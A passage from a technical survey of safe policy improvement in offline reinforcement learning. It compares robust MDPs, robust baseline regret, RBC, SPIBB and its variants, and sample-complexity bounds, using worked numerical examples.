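| Robust policy without a test | 2 × e-bar(pi*) | 2e | No |
| Robust policy, baseline's return known | 2 × e-bar(pi*) | 2e | Yes |
| Robust policy, baseline's return uncertain | 2 × e-bar(pi*) + 2 × e-bar(pi_B) | 4e | Yes |

When errors are equal everywhere, the full robust method's error term is twice the nominal policy's. The robust bound is better only when errors are uneven or the baseline's loss is the smaller of the two limits.

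Uneven errors are common because a log usually covers some actions far better than others. The nominal planner's search can pick a policy that relies on the simulator's least reliable entries, which makes e-bar(pi_sim) large. The average errors for the optimal policy and the baseline don't depend on the search, and the baseline's is often small because the baseline produced the data.

With gamma = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the multiplier is 90 and no loss can exceed 20. If the average radius is 0.02 for both the optimal policy and the baseline, the robust bound is 7.2. If the nominal policy visits state-action pairs with an average radius of 0.5, its bound is 46.8, which is uninformative because it exceeds 20. If the optimal policy also depends on rarely tried actions, the robust bound is just as uninformative.

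In the shop example, suppose vouchers keep 90% of customers, newsletters keep 80%, and the baseline is to send newsletters. The error term is about 440, which is too large to limit the loss because no return can exceed 100. The baseline's loss is 6.4, so the robust method can lose at most 6.4.

The planner can't calculate either limit, because both depend on P*. Using only the simulator and the radii, it can calculate another limit, which is the highest best-case return of any policy minus low(pi_0). In the shop this is 80 − 30.8, or about 49, which is still loose. A smaller bound doesn't imply a smaller loss, and the nominal policy may well do better than the robust one in a particular system.

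### Lowering the rewards instead

A planner can get a cruder lower bound from an ordinary MDP. The reward-adjusted MDP keeps the simulator's transition probabilities and lowers each reward in proportion to the radius:

adjusted reward = r(s,a) − gamma R_max/(1 − gamma) × e(s,a)

The penalty comes straight from the lemma. For any model in the ball, the return of a policy is below its simulated return by at most gamma R_max/(1 − gamma) times the expected discounted sum of the radii along its path in the simulator. Subtracting this amount step by step gives the adjusted reward. Hence, for every policy,

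return in the reward-adjusted MDP ≤ low(pi) ≤ rho(pi, P*)

Petrik and colleagues prove the first inequality as Proposition 13. The second requires P* to be in the ball, as before. The planner solves the adjusted MDP, applies the same test against the baseline, and gets a safe policy with the same bound on its loss.

The reward-adjusted MDP can be much more cautious than the robust MDP, even though their loss bounds are identical. In the robust MDP, the worst case lowers an action's value by at most gamma × (e(s,a)/2) × (highest value − lowest value). Values lie between −R_max/(1 − gamma) and R_max/(1 − gamma), so their spread is at most 2R_max/(1 − gamma). Substituting this maximum gives exactly the penalty in the reward-adjusted MDP. The adjustment therefore penalizes every error as if it moved the system from a state with the highest possible value to one with the lowest, even when the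 actual values are close together.

In the shop, the penalty is 90 times the radius.

| | Newsletter | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 10 | 8 |
| Adjusted reward | 1 | −28 |
| Return in the simulator | 35.7 | 42.1 |
| Worst-case return in the ball | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Return in the reward-adjusted MDP | 3.6 | −147 |

The shop's rewards are never negative, so a lower bound of −147 is weaker than the bound of 0 that holds without any calculation. Whenever the reward-adjusted policy passes the test, the robust policy passes too, because the robust policy's worst-case return is at least as high. The robust policy can also pass when the reward-adjusted policy fails.

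The main attraction is that any ordinary MDP solver can handle the adjusted rewards. The MDP with adjusted rewards also takes less computation to solve than the robust MDP, though not much less if robust value iteration sorts the next states only once per sweep.

In practice, planners may have to use a penalty too small for the guarantee to hold. When Laroche and colleagues tested the method, the best coefficient they found was 0.003, but the proof requires 19 with rewards bounded by 1 and their discount factor of 0.95. A much smaller penalty can still discourage rarely tried actions, but the adjusted return is no longer a lower bound.

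### The ten actions with a robust planner

In the earlier one-step example, one action is known to succeed with probability 0.6. Ten others succeed with probability 0.5, but the planner has tried each of them only ten times. The nominal planner chooses one of these worse actions about 85% of the time.

A robust planner needs a radius for each unknown action. There are two outcomes, success and failure, so the factor 2^S − 2 in Weissman's inequality is 2. With δ = 0.05 shared among ten actions,

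e = sqrt( (2/N) × log(2 × 10/0.05) ) = sqrt(11.98/N)

which is about 1.09 at N = 10. The adversary can lower a success rate by half the radius, or 0.55. Even an action that succeeded in all ten tries has a worst-case rate of only 0.45, so the robust planner always keeps the known action. Its true success rate is 0.6, compared with an average of 0.515 for the nominal choice.

An unknown action can replace the known one only if its worst-case success rate is above 0.6. The number of tries needed to get above that threshold depends on the action's observed success rate.

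| Observed success rate | Tries needed for each unknown action |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19 |
| 90% | 34 |
| 80% | 75 |
| 70% | 300 |
| 65% | 1,199 |

These requirements are stricter than 95% confidence requires. If all ten actions had true rates just below 0.6, the hardest case for the planner, and each was tried 34 times, the chance of a wrong switch would be about 0.06%, far below the permitted 5%.

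The extra caution does not lower the success rate when all ten alternatives are worse. If one of them instead has a true success rate of 70%, and the planner has tried each action 100 times, the nominal planner finds the better action about 97% of the time and achieves an average success rate of about 0.70. The robust planner switches only if the action succeeds at least 78 times in 100, which happens about 5% of the time, so its average stays close to 0.60. It would need about 300 tries of each action to have an even chance of switching.

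## Improving on an existing policy without excessive caution

The acceptance test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return. These returns usually come from different models, with bad transitions for the new policy and good ones for the baseline. The real system follows the same model whichever policy runs. An error that affects both policies equally can't change which is better, but in this test it both lowers the new policy's return and raises the baseline's.

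### A certain gain that the test rejects

Petrik and colleagues show the problem with a two-state example. In the first state, where everything is known, the baseline's action earns 0, the optimal action earns 1, and both lead to the second state. There the two policies take the same action, which adds 10 to the return under one model in the set and subtracts 10 under another.

| | Good model | Bad model |
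|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy is better by 1 under every model, but the test compares −9 with 10 and keeps the baseline. The baseline would fail the test against itself, because the test would compare −10 with 10. In this example, the test would reject any gain of up to 20, even if the gain holds under every model.

More data solve the problem, but slowly. If the simulator gives the two outcomes equal probability, a radius of e lets the second state add anything from −10e to 10e. The optimal policy then passes only if 1 − 10e is greater than 10e, which requires a radius below 0.05. By Weissman's inequality for two outcomes, reaching that radius at 95% confidence takes about 2,950 records of the second state, even though those records have no bearing on which policy is better.

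### Comparing both policies under the same model

Petrik and colleagues therefore subtract the two returns before looking for the worst case:

maximise, over all policies pi, the minimum over P in the set of [rho(pi, P) − rho(pi_B, P)]

They call the quantity inside the maximisation, which is itself a minimum, the robust baseline regret. "Regret" usually means a loss, but here a higher value is better, so a plainer name is the policy's guaranteed gain. pi_S denotes a policy with the highest guaranteed gain.

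This policy is safe whenever the set contains P*. The baseline's own guaranteed gain is 0, because its return minus itself is 0 under every model. The highest guaranteed gain is therefore at least 0, and

rho(pi_S, P*) − rho(pi_B, P*) ≥ guaranteed gain of pi_S ≥ 0

No separate test is needed. In the two-state example, the optimal policy has a guaranteed gain of 1 and is the solution.

A policy's guaranteed gain is at least low(pi) − high(pi_B), the margin that the test uses. Every policy that passes the test therefore has a positive guaranteed gain, but the test also rejects many policies that have one.

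The test also accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. With the new objective, the planner can change the action in states with good data and copy the baseline elsewhere. Errors in the copied states then largely cancel, but they do so completely only if both policies reach those states equally often, as in the example.

With a rectangular set, errors cancel only where the two policies take the same action in the same state. If the shop's baseline is to send newsletters, the new objective doesn't help with a switch to vouchers. The adversary can still lower voucher retention and raise newsletter retention at the same time, so the worst-case difference is 21.6 − 42.6 = −21, the same as the margin in the test.

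### When a mixture guarantees more than either action

Under sa-rectangular sets, an ordinary robust MDP always has a deterministic solution. The robust baseline regret problem may not, as Petrik and colleagues show with another small, undiscounted example. The starting state has two actions. Action 1 leads to a second state with unknown probability p and otherwise ends the process with a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the process with a reward of 2. The baseline takes action 1 and, if it reaches the second state, collects 2 there, although 3 is available.

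Any sensible new policy collects 3 in the second state, so only the first choice is open.

| | Return if p = 1 | Return if p = 0 | Gain if p = 1 | Gain if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1, then collect 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action alone guarantees any gain. Action 1 gains nothing if it never leads to the second state, and action 2 gains nothing if the baseline always reaches that state. The even mixture gains p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is.

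Mixing helps because the adversary's choice of p now also affects the baseline. A low p hurts action 1 but makes the baseline easier to beat with action 2. The standard robust method misses this gain. It chooses action 2, which has a worst-case return of 2, and then rejects it because the baseline's best-case return is also 2.

In this example, the best deterministic policy has a guarantee of 0 and the best randomised one has a guarantee of 1/2. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor bounds the loss from considering only deterministic policies. A hospital that can't assign treatments at random would have to accept the guarantee of 0.

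### How much this policy can lose

The bound on the loss of pi_S starts from how much the optimal policy beats the baseline. Call this the optimal policy's advantage. The guaranteed gain of pi_S is at least that of pi*, because pi_S has the highest one. Therefore

loss of pi_S ≤ (true advantage of pi*) − (guaranteed gain of pi*)

In the two-state example both terms are 1, so the loss of pi_S is 0. The standard method keeps the baseline and loses 1. If the certain gain and the uncertainty in the second state grow in proportion, the standard method's loss can become arbitrarily large, while the loss of pi_S stays at 0.

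The theorem that Petrik and colleagues state is weaker than this line. They replace the guaranteed gain of pi* with low(pi*) − high(pi_B), which treats the two policies separately again, and then apply the lemma on compounding errors to each. The resulting bound is the smaller of the baseline's own loss and a multiple of e-bar(pi*) + e-bar(pi_B). The standard robust method with its test has the same bound, so the theorem doesn't show the advantage of the new objective.

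This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose that under the true model the baseline returns 1 and another policy returns 1 + 2x, but under some other model in the set both return 1 + x. The better policy then has no guaranteed gain, so keeping the baseline is a valid solution, and the loss is 2x. Uncertainty about the optimal policy and uncertainty about the baseline each contribute x.

### Why the exact problem is hard

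For a single policy, the adversary can work state by state, because a lower value in any later state is always worse for that policy. With two policies, it must produce low values for one and high values for the other, often in the same state. Which effect matters more depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the adversary's choices in other states, so a single table of values is no longer enough.

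Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by encoding logical formulas in it, such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b). Deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes such a formula true is a standard NP-hard problem. In the encoding, the adversary's transitions stand for truth values, and each appearance of a variable has its own states. The baseline's route through the system checks that every appearance of a variable has the same value, and the new policy's route checks that each bracket contains a true term.

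The adversary can hold the new policy to −1 while the baseline gets +1, a difference of −2, only if some assignment passes both checks. Finding the worst model would therefore show whether the formula can be true. (The printed proof reverses some of these signs, but the construction needs them as given here.) So computing the guaranteed gain of a single given policy is already NP-hard, even without searching for the best one.

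### Taking the baseline's own transitions as exact

If the radius is 0 at every action the baseline takes, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, which the planner can solve in polynomial time. The baseline's return is then the same under every model in the set, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so maximising the guaranteed gain is the same as maximising the worst-case return.

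Petrik and colleagues turn this case into an approximate algorithm, which they label RBC in their experiments:

1. In each state, set the radius of the baseline's action to 0 and leave the other radii as they are.
2. Solve the robust MDP with these radii.
3. Return the resulting policy, without a test.

RBC finds the optimal policy in the two-state example. The second state's action now has a single fixed value, so the policies differ only by the certain gain of 1. In the shop, the baseline is newsletters. RBC treats the newsletters' simulated return of 35.7 as exact and chooses vouchers only if their worst-case return is higher. The vouchers' worst-case return on the current log is 21.6, so the shop keeps newsletters.

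Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the error in the baseline's transitions. First, the baseline usually produced the data, so its actions have the most records. Second, when both policies use a transition, an error in it often has little effect on the difference between them.

If the baseline's transitions are not known exactly, RBC has no proof of safety, because P* may lie outside the altered set even when the original set contains it. Suppose a longer trial confirmed the 90% estimate for vouchers and reduced their radius to 0.05. Their worst-case return is now 37.6, above 35.7, so RBC switches to vouchers. If newsletters actually keep 84% of customers and vouchers 88%, both within the original radii, the switch lowers the true return from 41.0 to 38.5. The exact method would have kept newsletters, because their best-case return is 42.6.

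An error of four percentage points is unlikely with 1,200 newsletter records. The greater danger is in states the baseline rarely visits. RBC sets the radius to 0 there too, even if the log contains only three records. If those three customers happened to do well, the new policy may send many more customers into that state, which is the mistake a nominal planner makes.

Laroche and colleagues have three objections to RBC. First, if the baseline gives every action some probability in every state, all radii become 0 and RBC reduces to nominal planning. Petrik and colleagues define the problem for deterministic baselines, so this case is outside their setting. Second, Laroche and colleagues say that making RBC safe would require adding back the conservative test, which always failed in their experiments. Third, they found the algorithm too slow for the many runs needed to measure its safety,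 though Ho and colleagues later published faster robust solvers, which weaken this objection.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which copies the baseline where there are fewer than m records and uses the simulator elsewhere. It requires the baseline's action probabilities and a choice of the threshold m.

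1. Mark every state-action pair with m or fewer records as uncertain.
2. Require the new policy to take each uncertain action with the same probability as the baseline does.
3. Among the policies that satisfy this rule, find the one with the highest return in the simulator.

The third step is ordinary policy iteration. In each state, the planner gives the best well-sampled action all the probability not reserved for uncertain actions. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a state that has four actions. The last column shows a variant that may take uncertain actions less often than the baseline, but never more often.

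| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough records? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A nominal planner would always take action 4, which looks best but has few records. SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.2 and moves the 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, which raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 to 3.0. The variant also drops action 1 and reaches 3.2, but it has no guarantee, and action 1 may look bad only because of a few unlucky records.

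SPIBB has a guarantee of approximate safety. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is below the baseline's by no more than

4 V_max/(1 − gamma) × sqrt( (2/m) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S/δ) ) − (gain in the simulator)

where V_max is a known limit on the size of any return, at most R_max/(1 − gamma). Laroche and colleagues suspect that half the constant 4 would be enough, but they have not proved it.

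Between two points where the new policy has a free choice, it does exactly what the baseline would have done, and the proof relies on this. Laroche and colleagues treat each stretch between these points as one long step. If the baseline produced the log, the log contains direct samples of these long steps. The planner then needs a good estimate of where each stretch ends and how much reward it yields, but not of every rarely sampled action along the way. The argument fails if some other policy collected the data, because its stretches would end differently.

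The bound is far too loose for the shop. With m just below 80, it allows a loss of about 1,600, although no return can exceed 100. A low threshold can still be a sensible rule in practice, but it has no useful guarantee.

SPIBB's policy can also change abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the shop's 80 voucher records came from a baseline that sends vouchers to a random one in sixteen customers. If m is 80 or more, SPIBB keeps this baseline unchanged. If m is 79, both actions count as well sampled, and SPIBB sends everyone vouchers, just as a nominal planner would. A robust method instead lowers its estimate for vouchers by an amount that shrinks gradually as records accumulate.

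SPIBB's fallback has an advantage over plain pessimism when every option in a state is uncertain. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) also tests R-MIN, which gives any state-action pair with too few records the lowest value possible in any MDP. A planner using R-MIN avoids routes that lead to such pairs, even if the current policy has used them for years without trouble. SPIBB keeps taking the uncertain actions as often as the baseline would in the same states.

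Copying the baseline policy requires knowing its action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the planner has only the log and must estimate them from it.

### Pooling records across similar states

SPIBB can't improve a deterministic baseline if the log contains only that baseline's decisions. Every other action then has no records, so the new policy must take it with the baseline's probability, which is 0. If the shop had always sent newsletters, SPIBB's policy would never send a voucher. RBC has much the same problem, since an action with no records has a radius of 2.

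*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) avoids this problem when several features describe each state and the planner knows which features influence which. Its example is heating three rooms. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature doesn't depend on the third. The planner can therefore pool records with the same temperatures in the first two rooms, whatever the temperature in the third.

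Factored SPIBB works as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate the distribution of its next value from all records that agree on the action and on the features that influence it.
2. Multiply these distributions to get the simulator's probability for each full next state.
3. Treat a state-action pair as well sampled only if every feature's distribution has enough records.
4. Copy the baseline at the other pairs and optimise the rest in the simulator, as before.

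The pooled records may come from other states, so an action can count as well sampled in a state where nobody has tried it. The method can therefore improve on a deterministic baseline, provided the baseline takes that action in a similar state.

The threshold changes too. For a target L1 error of e, the number of records needed for a feature is

(2 × F²/e²) × log(Q × 2^D/δ)

where F is the number of features, D the number of values the feature can take, and Q the number of separate distributions to estimate. The factor F² appears because each feature's error must be F times smaller for the errors to add up to at most e.

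Suppose the three rooms are in a row, each has ten temperature levels, and the heating is either on or off, which gives 1,000 states. At δ = 0.05, the ordinary formula for the radius requires about 1,407/e² records per pair, and the factored formula requires about 319/e². Pooling also gives each distribution for an outer room about ten times as many records. The middle room gains nothing from pooling because it depends on all three temperatures, so it determines when a pair counts as well sampled. With five rooms in a row, no room depends on more than three temperatures, so pooling would help with all of them.

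This depends on the assumed structure being right. If heat also reaches the first room from the third, for example through a shared duct, the pooled estimate can be wrong however many records there are, and the bound doesn't account for that error.

### A tighter guarantee for the same algorithm

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens SPIBB's guarantee without changing the algorithm. The bound is large mainly because of its 2^S term, which comes from the number of sets of next states. The paper removes this term by describing each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to states 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first question is whether the system moves to state 1. If not, the next is whether it moves to state 2, and so on. Each question has two outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^S.

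In the rewritten MDP, each question is an extra state with a single available action. Discounting stops in these extra states, so every policy has the same return as before. There are at most S² × A states in all, so the union bound has to cover more state-action pairs, and log(2 × S × A × 2^S/δ) becomes log(8 × S² × A²/δ). The planner never has to carry out this rewriting, which is used only in the proof.

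To limit the loss to zeta before counting any gain in the simulator, the threshold must now be

m = 32 V_max²/(zeta² × (1 − gamma)²) × log(8 × S² × A²/δ)

The new threshold therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while the original grows about linearly. For the earlier problem with 36 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the threshold falls from 33.6 to 15.0, so the guarantee needs less than half the data. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, it needs about a fifth of the data. The new bound is worse only when there are few states and relatively many actions, as in the shop.

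Wienhöft and colleagues derive a second bound by starting from a uniform prior on the answer to each question and computing an exact credible interval. It always needs fewer records than their first bound, but a computer has to find the threshold by search. The theorem as printed omits a factor of 2 that appears in their supporting lemma and summary table. Without that factor, the allowed loss never shrinks to 0, however much data there is. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses a slightly stricter version that halves the failure probability allotted to each question, which hardly changes the threshold.

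The improved guarantee still requires too much data to be practical. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that a problem with 100 states needs over 10 million records per state-action pair to limit the loss to 0.1, when returns are at most 1 and gamma is 0.95. Like Laroche and colleagues, they therefore use much smaller thresholds in their experiments.

### A softer rule and a failed proof

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

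sum over a of e(s,a) × |pi(a|s) − pi_B(a|s)| ≤ budget

so that changes to well-sampled actions are cheap and changes to poorly sampled ones are expensive. In the shop, moving a share x of customers from newsletters to vouchers uses (0.1 + 0.4) × x. A budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.2, which would raise the share who get vouchers from about 6% to 26%. Ordinary SPIBB would either leave it at 6% or raise it to 100%.

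The paper presented these algorithms, called Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe, and later work repeated the claim. Scholl and colleagues show that the claim doesn't hold. The proof assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly along a path, meaning that the average radius at the next step must be less than 1/gamma times the current radius.

Their counterexample has one starting state and a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. The records for the starting state are divided among the final states, so each final state has about one nth as many. Because the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, the radius at a final state is on average at least sqrt(n) times the radius at the starting state. The assumption therefore fails whenever sqrt(n) exceeds 1/gamma, which takes only two final states at gamma = 0.9. Records are divided in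 the same way in almost any system where one state can lead to several others, so the counterexample is not unusual.

The original paper has another theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but the theorem requires a property that the algorithms have only if they stop after one round of policy iteration. Scholl and colleagues modify the algorithms so that their policies always have this property, and they prove the modified version safe. They find that its bound, like those of the other provably safe methods, becomes useful only with huge amounts of data. The counterexample does not affect SPIBB's own guarantee, because its proof doesn't use the assumption.

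### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the SPIBB rule as a practical substitute for a guarantee that covers every state-action pair. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so because the full guarantee needs a "substantial" amount of data for each pair. It combines safe policy improvement with shielding, which blocks actions likely to violate a separate safety requirement.

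*SNPL* (2025) returns to accepting or rejecting whole policies. For each policy on a list of candidates, it computes lower bounds on the changes in several measures that the organisation wants to protect. It then picks the candidate with the best estimated result on the main goal among those whose bounds are all above zero, or keeps the baseline if there are none. It avoids splitting the sample by using the same data to choose and evaluate candidates. To make this possible, it adds random noise when narrowing the list, which limits how much the choice can depend on chance features of the log, and then corrects the bounds for the dependence that remains. Because it judges each policy as a whole, it can still reject a candidate that is excellent in most states and doubtful in a few.

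## How many samples each method needs in theory

The guarantees in the last section require millions of records per state-action pair, even for problems of modest size. Part of that requirement comes from the difficulty of learning a good policy from data, and part comes from the L1 ball itself. Published sample counts don't clearly show how much each contributes, because many of the counts for robust planning concern a different question from the shop's.

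### Two meanings of the radius

In the shop, the radius covers estimation error. The log comes from the same system the policy will run in, so P-hat differs from P* only because the log is finite. This statistical radius shrinks roughly as 1/sqrt(N(s,a)).

A fixed radius allows for a difference between the system that produced the data and the system in which the policy will run. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a treatment rule learned from one hospital's records and used in another hospital. More records from the first hospital do not show how different the second one is, so the planner has to choose the radius on other grounds, and it stays the same as N grows.

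A planner can face both estimation error and a mismatch between the sampled and deployed systems. If P-hat is within 0.26 of the sampled system and the sampled system is within 0.1 of the deployed one, then P-hat is within 0.36 of the deployed one. More data reduce only the estimation error, so this bound can shrink towards 0.1 but not below it.

The measure of success also depends on the type of radius. With a statistical radius, the goal is a small loss under P*. With a fixed radius, the goal is usually a policy whose worst-case return over a ball around the sampled system is within epsilon of the best achievable. Such a policy can still have a much lower return than the nominal policy if the deployed system is identical to the sampled one.

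The loss bounds of Petrik and colleagues use a statistical radius, but most of the recent theory on sample sizes for robust MDPs, including the work of Yang, Zhang and Zhang, assumes a fixed radius.

### Certifying a small loss with the L1 ball

Suppose every state-action pair has N records, so that every radius equals e. The loss bound for the robust method with its test against the baseline is then 4 gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × e. To guarantee a loss of at most epsilon, the planner needs

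e ≤ (1 − gamma)² × epsilon/(4 gamma R_max)

Weissman's inequality gives e² = (2/N) × log(S × A × 2^S/δ). Solving for N,

N = 32 gamma² R_max²/((1 − gamma)⁴ × epsilon²) × [S × log 2 + log(S × A/δ)]

There are S × A pairs, so with R_max fixed and logarithms ignored, the total is of order

S²A/((1 − gamma)⁴ × epsilon²)

The factor of S² is the quadratic growth already noted for the L1 ball. The fourth power of 1/(1 − gamma) appears because the bound on the loss contains 1/(1 − gamma)² and the number of samples grows with the square of that term. For the same epsilon, raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples by about 10,000.

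### What nominal planning needs

When every pair has the same number of independent samples, nominal planning needs only about

SA/((1 − gamma)³ × epsilon²)

samples in all. The result goes back to Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, who proved that this many samples are enough to estimate the value of every action under optimal play to within epsilon. (A generative model lets the planner draw a next state for any state and action it chooses.) Accurate values don't immediately give an equally good policy, because small errors can change the chosen action in many states, and the losses add up over time.

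Extending the result to policies took several more papers. According to *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026), the 2013 version by Azar and colleagues covered policies only for epsilon up to about sqrt(1/(S × (1 − gamma))), which is 0.53 for 36 states and gamma = 0.9. Later work raised the limit, in one case by adding small random perturbations to the rewards. Zurek and Chen prove the bound for the ordinary nominal policy and every epsilon up to 1/(1 − gamma), with only log(SA/δ) as the extra factor. They also prove that no method that fixes the number of samples per pair in advance can improve on this order. Azar and colleagues had also claimed a lower bound for adaptive sampling, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in that proof.

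Compared with the L1 certificate, the bound for nominal planning lacks one factor of S and one factor of 1/(1 − gamma).

The factor of S disappears because the planner needs only the average value of the next state to be accurate, not every probability. Suppose two actions can each lead to 1,000 next states, and the planner is given the value of each state, which is either 1 or 0. One action reaches a state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. With 800 records of each action, the nominal planner picks the wrong one about three times in 100,000.

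On the same data, Weissman's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives a radius of about 1.32, so the adversary can move 66% of the probability. Both actions then usually have a worst-case value of 0, and the robust planner has no basis for choosing between them. It would start to choose correctly with about 1,000 records of each action. It would need about 139,000 of each to show that the better action's worst case exceeds the other's best case. A confidence bound on the average value alone would need about 740 of each.

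That shortcut works because the values of the next states are known before the data arrive. In an MDP they depend on the same data, which is why the L1 ball covers every possible value function. Proofs for nominal planning need to cover far fewer. One technique, which Zurek and Chen credit to Agarwal and colleagues, studies a copy of the MDP in which a given state has a fixed value, so the values elsewhere don't depend on the records for that state. The proof has to consider many possible fixed values, but each is a single number, so a grid of them adds only a logarithmic factor. Zurek and Chen replace the grid with its two endpoints, which works because a certain error term is monotone in the fixed value.

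The number of samples needed grows more slowly with the horizon when the analysis accounts for variance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's total reward can range over 1/(1 − gamma). The 1/(1 − gamma)² in the L1 argument comes from allowing an error proportional to this whole range at every step. But if the next state's value varied that much at every step, the total reward would have a larger variance than its range permits. Accounting for this limit reduces the combined error to about 1/(1 − gamma)^1.5, and the number of samples scales with the square of that error, which gives the third power.

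These results describe growth rates, and the constants matter in small problems. The table gives the number of samples per pair that guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of 1/(1 − gamma), with 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the L1 calculations can use R_max = 1/2.

| States | gamma | Robust method with test, L1 bound | Nominal policy, L1 bound | Nominal policy, Zurek and Chen |
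|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.1 million | 0.5 million | 15 million |
| 36 | 0.99 | 258 million | 65 million | 147 million |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 5.5 billion | 1.4 billion | 193 million |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 54 billion | 14 billion | 224 million |

For 36 states, the older L1 argument gives a better guarantee for the nominal policy than the newer theorem, because the newer theorem's proof has a constant of 37² = 1,369. With 1,000 states or more, the newer theorem gives the better guarantee. In the last row, 224 million samples per pair guarantee that the nominal policy loses at most 10. With the same samples, the L1 bound for the robust method is about 156, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 100.

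The sample sizes in the table are sufficient, but the policies may well be good with far fewer samples. A policy with a small loss can also be unsafe, because it can still be worse than the baseline. For example, if the baseline is within 2 of the best possible return, a nominal policy with a guaranteed loss of at most 10 can be worse than the baseline. Equal sampling is the most favourable case for nominal planning, because it avoids thinly sampled actions that could look good by luck.

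### How a fixed radius changes the count

With a fixed radius, the planner estimates the sampled system, draws a ball of the chosen size around the estimate and solves the robust MDP. It needs only enough data to estimate the centre of the ball accurately.

Some papers measure the radius in total variation and others in L1. The table gives every radius e in L1 distance, so a total variation radius of 0.1 becomes e = 0.2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular, and the counts are totals that omit constants and logarithms. Any bound that changes with the radius does so at e of order 1 − gamma.

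| Result | Small fixed radius | Large fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhang and Zhang | S²A/(e² (1 − gamma)⁴ epsilon²) | the same |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S²A/((1 − gamma)⁴ epsilon²) | the same |
| Clavier and colleagues | SA/((1 − gamma)³ epsilon²) | SA/((1 − gamma)⁴ epsilon²) |
| Shi and colleagues | SA/((1 − gamma)³ epsilon²) | SA/((1 − gamma)² e epsilon²) |
| For comparison: nominal planning, no shift | SA/((1 − gamma)³ epsilon²) | – |

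The bound of Yang, Zhang and Zhang can't be tight when the radius e is small. Its full form contains (2 + e)²/e², which is 9 at e = 1 and about 40,000 at e = 0.01. But as e approaches 0, the robust problem becomes ordinary planning, which needs a finite number of samples.

Panaganti and Kalathil removed this blow-up. Their theorem still requires about 380 million samples per state-action pair for 36 states and 4 actions at gamma = 0.9, epsilon = 1 and 95% confidence. Its bound has the same order as that of the L1 certificate, although the two results concern different problems. In their proof, the extra factor of S comes from a covering argument over possible value functions. They wrote that they did not know whether this factor, or the extra 1/(1 − gamma), was fundamental.

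*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) removes the factor of S for every radius. Its sample bound also has the same order as the bound for nominal planning when e is below (1 − gamma)/(2 gamma), which is 0.056 at gamma = 0.9 and 0.005 at gamma = 0.99. The bounds keep the same order for s-rectangular sets, where Yang, Zhang and Zhang needed another factor of A.

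*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds for the sa-rectangular case that match up to logarithmic factors when epsilon is small enough. Surprisingly, a large radius reduces the number of samples needed. At gamma = 0.99 and radius e = 0.4, robust planning needs about a twentieth as many samples as nominal planning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

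A short calculation shows why. Let M be the highest worst-case value of any state and m the lowest. From any state, the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability e/2 and leave the remaining probabilities in proportion. Therefore

M ≤ 1 + gamma × [(1 − e/2) × M + (e/2) × m]

Subtracting m from both sides and using m ≥ 0 gives

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − gamma × (1 − e/2))

At gamma = 0.99, the values of different states can differ by as much as 100 without an adversary, but by at most 4.8 with an adversary and e = 0.4. When the values of the next states differ less, the estimated averages are less noisy, so fewer samples are enough.

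Needing fewer samples to solve the robust problem doesn't mean that the robust policy will do better in the real system, though. The robust problem is less ambitious because the adversary cuts short every long-term plan, so the planner doesn't need enough data to tell which long-term plan is best. In the extreme case of e = 2, the transition data don't affect the policy at all.

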